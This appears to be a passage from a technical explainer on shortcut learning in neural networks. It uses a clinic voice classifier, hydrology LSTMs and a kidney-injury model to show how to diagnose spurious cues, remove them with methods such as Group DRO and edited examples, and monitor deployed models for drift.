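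The forget gate multiplies an error in a cell's starting value at each step, so the error shrinks like any other change to c. With a forget gate of 0.8, about a fifth of the error is left after seven days; with a forget gate of 0.99, 93% is left. The long memory an LSTM uses to track snow therefore also preserves errors in its starting values.

This is not a shortcut, because the network isn't relying on a misleading cue in the data, so reversing a marker or removing an input would not reveal it. To find it, an examiner has to record c on both sides of the handover and compare the second LSTM's starting values with those it reaches after running for a while. The examiner can also give the second LSTM the weather that actually occurred. If the jump is still there, errors in the weather forecast can't be the cause.

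The second version runs both LSTM layers through the whole period, which removes the handover at the start of the forecast. The effect on accuracy is unclear because Cohen and colleagues illustrate the fault with one randomly chosen basin, don't report how often it occurred, and changed the design and the training data together. Without GraphCast, the two changes improved accuracy in familiar basins but not in unfamiliar ones.

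### A kidney model that did worse in women

The best-known hospital case concerns acute kidney injury, which D'Amour and colleagues also studied. In 2019, researchers at DeepMind published a recurrent network that predicted the injury from the records of American military veterans, about 94% of whom were men. The work used stored records, so it shows only what might happen on a ward.

In 2022, Cao and colleagues reproduced the main parts of that model in *Generalizability of an acute kidney injury prediction model across health systems*. They trained their version on veterans and tested it on both veterans and patients at a large academic hospital. It did worse for women in both groups. For milder injuries, its predicted risks were poorly calibrated, meaning they didn't match how often women had the injury. For more severe injuries, it was worse at ranking women who would develop the injury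 above those who would not.

Cao and colleagues tested whether the model did worse for women because it had been trained on too few of them. They updated it with data from the academic hospital, where the numbers of men and women were balanced. This largely closed the gap at that hospital, but among veterans the model still did worse for women.

Cao and colleagues concluded that sample size alone could not explain the difference. That seems right, although the experiment leaves several explanations open. Women who have served in the military may differ medically from other women in hospital, or the veterans' hospitals may record their care differently. The model may also rely on a cue whose meaning differs between the sexes.

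### Telling three failures apart

A drop in accuracy in a new place can come from a shortcut, from a group that was rare in the training data, or from inputs outside the range the network trained on. The overall score is no help in telling them apart. Suppose three networks each score 99% on held-out recordings from the first clinic and about 90% at a second clinic:

- One is the example network, s + 0.4m, and the marker is random at the second clinic.
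- One guesses whenever a patient speaks with a certain accent. Such patients made up 2% of the training data and are 20% of the second clinic's patients.
- One makes random errors in 1% of ordinary cases and guesses on any recording louder than those it trained on. The second clinic's microphone makes 20% of recordings that loud.

| Test at the second clinic | Shortcut | Rare group | Outside the range |
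|---|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 90% | 90% | 89% |
| Marker agrees / conflicts with the label | 100% / 80% | 90% / 90% | 89% / 89% |
| Other accents / the rare accent | 90% / 90% | 100% / 50% | 89% / 89% |
| Normal / loud recordings | 90% / 90% | 90% / 90% | 99% / 50% |
| Predictions that change when the marker is reversed | 20% | none | none |

The table applies when accent, loudness and the marker are unrelated, but in real data they often go together. If most patients with the rare accent attend on days when the clinic uses the loud microphone, both splits will show a gap. The examiner then has to compare accents among recordings of equal loudness.

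Changing one thing at a time gives a clearer answer. Reversing the marker changes predictions only in the network with the shortcut. Turning the loud recordings down to a normal level should restore the third network's accuracy. For the rare accent, the equivalent experiment is to add training examples with that accent and see whether the gap closes, as Cao and colleagues did with women.

The failures can also occur together, and then one experiment isn't enough. A shortcut often causes most of its errors in a small group, as with the blond men in the celebrity photographs, where the cue worked in training because such men were rare. Adding cases from the group then reduces the errors both because the network learns more about the group and because the cue becomes less reliable. To separate these effects, the examiner can add cases from the group in which the cue still agrees with the label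 as often as before. If the gap still closes, the network mainly lacked examples.

For the kidney model, an examiner could start with the women whose injuries it missed. If their records contain laboratory values that were rare in the training data, the model may have had too few similar examples to learn from. If the values are ordinary, the examiner could edit one suspect cue at a time, such as the hour of a blood test or the choice of tests, and compare how much the predictions change for women and for men with similar results.

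## Removing a shortcut and monitoring the model in use

An examiner who has confirmed a shortcut can change the training data, the network's design, or the values inside the trained network. Each remedy can fail. Conditions can also change after a remedy has worked, so someone has to keep checking the model while it is in use.

### Dropping the cue

The simplest remedy is to delete the cue from the inputs and train again. D'Amour and colleagues trained an LSTM version of their kidney model without the timestamp. On ordinary test records it scored 36.8, against 34.6 to 36.6 for the networks that had the timestamp, so removing the cue did not lower the score. They expect this result when underspecification is the only problem, because ruling out the bad rules still leaves good ones that fit the data equally well.

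The network's state still contained information about the time of day. A small extra output, trained on that state without changing the network, predicted the time of day with 85% accuracy. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time, because the records divide the day into four periods. D'Amour and colleagues attribute the result to other inputs that vary with the time of day. The network may not use this information, but the examiner should edit those inputs too before concluding that the shortcut is gone.

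Filtering the hum out of the clinic's recordings might still leave the microphone's frequency response as a cue to the label. The hum matches the label in 95% of recordings. If the frequency response matches the hum in 98% of recordings, whatever the diagnosis, it matches the label in 0.95 × 0.98 + 0.05 × 0.02, or about 93%, of recordings. A retrained network could learn a shortcut nearly as strong as the hum.

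Dropping a cue can also lower accuracy where the cue was useful. Suppose 10% of patients say too little for the model to classify them by voice. For those patients, the marker gives the right answer 95% of the time, while guessing is right 50% of the time, so removing the marker lowers overall accuracy at the original clinic by 4.5 percentage points. At a clinic where the marker is random, removing it doesn't lower accuracy. A lower score on the old test set can therefore mean that the model has stopped using the shortcut.

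### Adding edited examples

Instead of hiding the cue, the examiner can make it useless. For every training recording, they add a copy with the marker reversed and the label unchanged, so that marker and label agree in exactly half the cases. Under the exponential loss from the first section, the best weight for the marker is

```
b = ½ ln(share of cases that agree / share that conflict)
```

This gives the earlier value of 1.47 when 95% of cases agree, and zero when 50% do.

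Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, compared five remedies on image classifiers. One of them, counterfactual knowledge distillation, finds the edits automatically. A generative model changes each training case just enough to flip the classifier's decision, and a teacher, normally a human expert, judges whether the true class has changed too. If it hasn't, the method adds the edited case to the training data with its old label.

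In the example network, reversing the marker of a faint positive case moves the score from 0.7 to −0.1. A doctor who listens to the edited recording still hears the disorder, so the case is labelled positive despite its conflicting marker, a combination that was rare in the data. The method doesn't need a list of cues, and it can work even when the data contain no conflicting cases. But for the clinic, it would need a generator whose recordings are realistic enough for a doctor to judge.

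### Making conflicting cases count more

If the data already contain conflicting cases, the examiner can give them more weight. With 50 conflicts among 1,000 cases, counting each conflict 19 times gives them the same total weight as the other 950. This makes the fit noisier. By the usual formula for effective sample size, (sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights), the 1,000 weighted cases are equivalent to about 190 equally weighted ones.

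Group distributionally robust optimization (Group DRO) adjusts the weights during training. It minimises the loss of whichever group is doing worst, where the groups are usually the combinations of label and cue:

```
ordinary training:  min over θ of  [average loss over all cases]
Group DRO:          min over θ of  max over groups g of  [average loss over group g]
```

Here θ stands for the network's weights. In practice, the algorithm trains on all groups at every step and gives more weight to those whose loss has been high. The two objectives disagree about the example network:

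| Rule | Loss over all cases | Loss where the marker agrees | Loss where it conflicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| s + 0.4m | 0.269 | 0.257 | 0.499 |
| s | 0.361 | 0.361 | 0.361 |

Ordinary training goes by the first column of losses, so it favours the shortcut. Group DRO compares 0.499 with 0.361 and favours s.

A large network can make Group DRO ineffective by memorising the rare cases. On one of Delzer and Bender's synthetic datasets, a classifier with ordinary training classified every training image correctly but only 1.8% of test images in its worst group. Once the training loss is close to zero in every group, no group has a clearly higher loss than the others. Group DRO therefore relies on strong weight decay, which penalises large weights, and on stopping training early.

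Group DRO also needs to know the cue's value for every training and validation case, which few datasets record. *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) gives the worst-group accuracy of Group DRO and of two methods that use group labels only for validation:

| Benchmark | Group DRO | Just Train Twice | MAPLE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds (photographs) | 91.4% | 86.7% | 91.7% |
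| CelebA (photographs) | 88.9% | 81.1% | 88.0% |
| MultiNLI (sentence pairs) | 77.7% | 72.6% | 72.7% |
| CivilComments (online comments) | 70.0% | 69.3% | 64.1% |

Just Train Twice gives extra weight to the cases that a first network got wrong, assuming that most of them are conflicts. In the example network, all of these cases are conflicts, but they make up only a fifth of the total conflicts. MAPLE performs about as well as Group DRO on photographs but 5 to 6 points worse on text, so missing labels can still reduce performance.

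More recent methods do better with fewer group labels. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) weights individual cases instead of groups. It uses group labels only for validation, but matches or beats several methods that use them for all the training data. The method in *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) trains without any group labels. It narrowly beat Group DRO on a set of skin images, but on another dataset it trailed methods that use group labels for validation.

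Weighting becomes harder with several cues because, as *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025) points out, the groups shrink with each added cue. If two cues independently conflict with the label in 5% of recordings each, both conflict in only 0.25%.

Some methods need no groups and instead weight the data until two kinds of input become independent. *Deep Stable Representation Learning on Electronic Health Records* (Luo, Liu and Liu, 2022) does this for models that predict diagnoses from a patient's history. People with diabetes often take insulin, so a model may predict complications of diabetes from insulin use rather than from the diabetes itself. It could then fail on patients whose insurance doesn't cover insulin. The method encodes past diagnoses and procedures separately, then weights the cases to reduce the dependence between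 the two encodings. It measures that dependence with the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion, which captures nonlinear as well as linear dependence. The paper reports large gains for five existing models on data that differed from the training data.

In the example network, weights that made s and m independent would also make the marker useless for predicting the label. But the method needs the evidence and the cue as separate inputs, and a recording mixes the voice with the hum.

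### Building in a physical law

Sometimes the examiner knows a law that every correct prediction must obey and can build it into the network. Wi and Steinschneider tested a mass-conserving LSTM, an existing design whose cell state represents water stored in a river basin. With x for the day's precipitation, one step is:

```
u_t = R_t c_(t-1) + i_t x_t     water in each cell
h_t = o_t * u_t                 water released
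c_t = (1 − o_t) * u_t           water kept
```

The entries of the input gate i add up to 1, and so do the entries in each column of the matrix R, which moves water between cells. The network therefore can't create or lose water. The gates still depend on temperature and other inputs. The predicted flow is the sum of h over all cells except one, the "trash cell", which takes water that evaporates or otherwise leaves the basin.

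The trash cell can remove any amount of water, however. Wi and Steinschneider's own variant limits it to the potential evapotranspiration (PET) and returns the excess to the river:

```
flow_t = (sum of h_t over the other cells) + max(0, trash_t − PET_t)
```

If the trash cell releases 6 mm on a day when PET is 4 mm, 2 mm goes back to the river.

In the warming test from the previous section, the mass-conserving LSTM, like the plain one, responded little to the choice of PET formula. Only the variant with the evaporation limit followed the conventional models, losing much less water when PET came from the energy budget. Adding the limit caused little loss of accuracy. In basins whose flow records were not in the training data, all three LSTMs had a median Kling–Gupta efficiency (another score on which 1 is perfect) above 0.71, while conventional models using settings from a nearby basin scored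 0.54 to 0.58.

The water in the variant's trash cell also matched satellite-based estimates of evaporation about as well as the best conventional models did, although the variant was not trained on measured evaporation. This match is weaker evidence than it looks, because the satellite-based estimates and the network's PET input both rely on the Priestley–Taylor formula. The limit also assumes that water leaves only by evaporation, which is reasonable around the Great Lakes but not where canals or groundwater carry water into another basin.

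Building one physical law into a network doesn't ensure that it obeys others. *HydroTuring* has 37 physics tests, most of which use an artificial river basin. It includes five versions of another mass-conserving network, saved at different points in training. All five balanced their water to within 0.001% of precipitation, yet each failed between two and six other tests. In the worst version, doubling a storm's size raised the total flow by 1.17 times the added rain. Some failures may reflect distribution shift, because the artificial basin and its weather don't match any real river.

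Voices obey no comparable conservation law, so the clinic has to rely on other remedies.

### Changing the trained network

The examiner can also repair a network by refitting only its final layer on a small dataset with equal numbers of cases from each group. This method is called deep feature reweighting. In the example network, it would change the final weights from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.5 and 0.5, so that the marker cancels out.

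Another option is to erase the marker's direction from the state, using the projection described in the section on probing. In the earlier ablations, the example network gave the right answer in every case after this erasure, whereas deleting a single unit left the marker with some influence.

Both repairs assume that the cells hold the marker in equal and opposite amounts, and a gate can change that. If a late input lowers the first cell's forget gate to 0.2 while the second cell keeps everything, the scores become:

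| Repair | Score | Accuracy if the marker matches in 95% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.28s + 0.04m | 100% |
| Equal final weights | 0.6s − 0.2m | 81% |
| Direction erased at the last step | 0.6s − 0.2m | 81% |
| Direction erased before the gate closes | 0.28s | 100% |

The unrepaired network was already right on every sequence with this late input, and two of the repairs make it less accurate. It is safer to erase the direction as soon as the marker enters the state, then test the repaired network on many kinds of sequence. *BiasFlow* (2026) makes the related point that high accuracy in the worst group doesn't guarantee that the earlier layers have become insensitive to the cue.

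Repairs to image classifiers have had side effects too. In *Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors* (2026), fine-tuning only slightly reduced reliance on a planted pattern. Another method adds the pattern's direction to the training cases instead of erasing it. This reduced the reliance but lowered accuracy on images both with and without the pattern.

### How the remedies compare

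Delzer and Bender tested their five remedies under conditions like those a small clinic might face. In most tests there were 800 training images, with only eight in each group where the cue was misleading. They used five collections of images, four of them in two versions. The table averages their results over the nine datasets, with correct group labels for the methods that need them:

| Remedy | Average accuracy across groups | Accuracy in the worst group |
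|---|---|---|
| None | 65% | 22% |
| Refitting the last layer | 69% | 36% |
| Group DRO | 71% | 48% |
| Erasing the cue's direction | 75% | 48% |
| Penalising sensitivity to the cue's direction | 79% | 61% |
| Adding edited examples | 84% | 63% |

Adding edited examples gave the highest average accuracy on six of the nine datasets. But the teacher that judged those examples was a second network trained on balanced data, which the other methods couldn't use. On one version of the Camelyon17 hospital images, the edited examples didn't improve average accuracy and lowered worst-group accuracy from 42% to 36%.

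Most tests refitted the last layer on only 32 images, which put this method at a disadvantage. On a medical dataset, where it used 372 images, it raised average accuracy across groups from 72.5% to 82.7%, close to the 83.9% achieved with edited examples.

The researchers also tried to infer the group labels by clustering attribution maps. On four of the nine datasets, the inferred labels were too poor to use. Most validation sets contained only two images from each rare group, so validation accuracy was an unreliable way to choose settings.

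The ranking may not hold for LSTMs, but a shortage of conflicting cases would hamper most of these methods in any network. The clinic would probably gain more from recording patients and volunteers in both rooms than from choosing a better algorithm.

### Why alarms on single inputs miss the change

Suppose the clinic uses the unrepaired example network and then starts assigning people to rooms at random. The marker's agreement with the label falls from 95% to 50%, and accuracy drops from 99% to 90%. Half of all recordings still have the hum, and the voices are the same as before, so an alarm that checks each input separately stays silent. Other quantities do change:

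| Quantity | Agreement of 95% | Agreement of 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Recordings with the hum | 50% | 50% |
| Recordings with clear evidence | 80% | 80% |
| Marker matches the sign of the evidence | 95% | 50% |
| Prediction matches the marker | 96% | 60% |
| Score closer to zero than 0.65 | 5% | 50% |
| Expected errors in 200 labelled cases | 2 | 20 |

Comparing the marker with the evidence requires a measure of the evidence that doesn't depend on the marker. Comparing the marker with the network's predictions is easier but less reliable. A network that always followed the marker would match it in 100% of cases both before and after the change, so this alarm would fail when the network relies on the marker most.

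*Causal Time Series Generation via Diffusion Models* (2025) uses a simple check for unstable relations that also suits monitoring. It sorts cases into bins by one variable, then compares the average of another variable in each bin between datasets. In the clinic's training data, the marker averages 0.9 among recordings with clear positive evidence, and after the change it averages zero. A batch of 200 recordings has about 80 in this bin, which gives a standard error of 0.11, so the clinic would easily detect the difference. However, the check covers only one pair of variables at a time, and someone has to choose the pairs.

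### When labels arrive late

Counting errors is the most direct check. An alarm set at seven errors in 200 labelled cases would go off by chance in about one batch in 230 and would almost never miss a fall in agreement to 50%. If agreement fell only to 75%, the clinic would expect ten errors, and the alarm would fail to go off in about one batch in eight.

Labels may come too late for this to prevent harm. A river gauge can report the true flow within a day, but confirming a diagnosis might take six months. With 200 patients a month, the example network would make about 120 errors in those six months instead of 12.

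Some labels never become available, and others are misleading. If doctors follow up only the patients the network flags, those it misses stay in the records as healthy. With the kidney model, treatment after a correct alarm might prevent the injury and make the alarm look false. Promptly checking the diagnoses of a small random sample of patients, whatever the network predicted, would address the missing follow-up but not the effect of treatment.

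The clinic can also estimate accuracy before the labels arrive. When the marker conflicts with the evidence, the example network is wrong in 20% of cases before and after the change, because only the share of conflicts has changed. Once the clinic has measured that error rate, it can count how often conflicts occur, here in half of cases, and calculate an accuracy of 1 − 0.2 × 0.5 = 90%. The estimate fails if the evidence has become fainter or less reliable.

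### Drift in the hidden states

Monitoring the hidden states doesn't require a list of cues, but comparing the states' averages is not enough. In the example network, both cells average zero before and after the change, but their spread changes. The standard deviation of 10 × c2 rises from 0.54 to 1.03 because conflicting cases, which push this cell to its largest values, are now common.

The squared Mahalanobis distance combines all the units into one number:

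```
d² = (c − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (c − μ)
```

Here μ is the average state in the training data and Σ is its covariance matrix, which describes how the units vary together. The average of d² over the training data equals the number of units, which is 2 in the example, and it rises to about 7.5 after the change. A layer of 128 units has 8,256 separate variances and covariances, so estimating Σ takes many recordings. The clinic should also compare states at the same step of a sequence, since states change as the sequence goes on.

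Such an alarm doesn't show that predictions have become worse. The version of the example network with equal final weights has the same cells, so it would trigger the same alarm while making no mistakes. A new microphone could trigger it too. The alarm is still a good reason to label some recent cases quickly.

### Testing again after each retraining

After retraining, the examiner has to repeat the input edits, because the weights are new and results from the old network are a poor guide to how the new one will respond. D'Amour and colleagues moved early-morning records to the afternoon and removed some laboratory tests. One LSTM then changed 394 decisions from "not at risk" to "at risk", and another, trained from a different seed, changed 764. Only 103 of these changes occurred in both networks.

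The clinic can keep its paired recordings from the two rooms and use them to test every new version. *HydroTuring* recommends similar checks on versions saved during training. Longer training did not make the mass-conserving network more physically realistic. Of its five saved versions, the one from after 27 passes through the data failed two tests, and the one from after 2,707 passes failed six.

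Testing a model on a single edited case isn't enough. *HydroTuring* also includes a deliberately faulty model that never predicts more than 25 mm of runoff a day. This model passed the extreme-rain test on four of ten randomly generated weather records. Requiring a model to pass on all three of a set of three records would catch the faulty one with 116 of the 120 possible sets. The examiner should also keep some test cases secret, because developers can tune a network to tests they know.

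### When to fall back on a simpler model

The clinic should decide in advance when to stop using the network and what to use instead. Suppose a simple rule based on one voice measurement is 93% accurate regardless of the marker. The example network is less accurate than this once the marker conflicts with the label in more than 35% of cases (1 − 0.2 × 0.35 = 93%), so the clinic could switch to the rule at that point. If missing a patient is worse than a false alarm, the clinic should compare the expected harm of the two models instead of their accuracy.

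A flood service that switched from the LSTM to a conventional model at every alarm would lose accuracy. In Wi and Steinschneider's training basins, the conventional models had a median Kling–Gupta efficiency of 0.77 to 0.79 over the training years, while all three LSTMs scored at least 0.88. The service might therefore switch only in conditions where tests have shown the LSTM to be unreliable.

The fallback needs testing too. In *HydroTuring*, conventional models passed 76% of the tests that applied to them, and AI models passed 74%. A simple classifier trained on the clinic's old recordings could also learn to use the hum.

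The clinic can also check each case by running the recording through the network twice, the second time with the marker reversed, and referring the person to a doctor if the prediction changes. In the example network, this check refers the 20% of cases with faint evidence. Those cases include every error, no matter how often the marker agrees with the label. The check works only for cues that the clinic knows about and can edit cleanly. For other cues, the clinic depends on its alarms and on the random sample of confirmed diagnoses.
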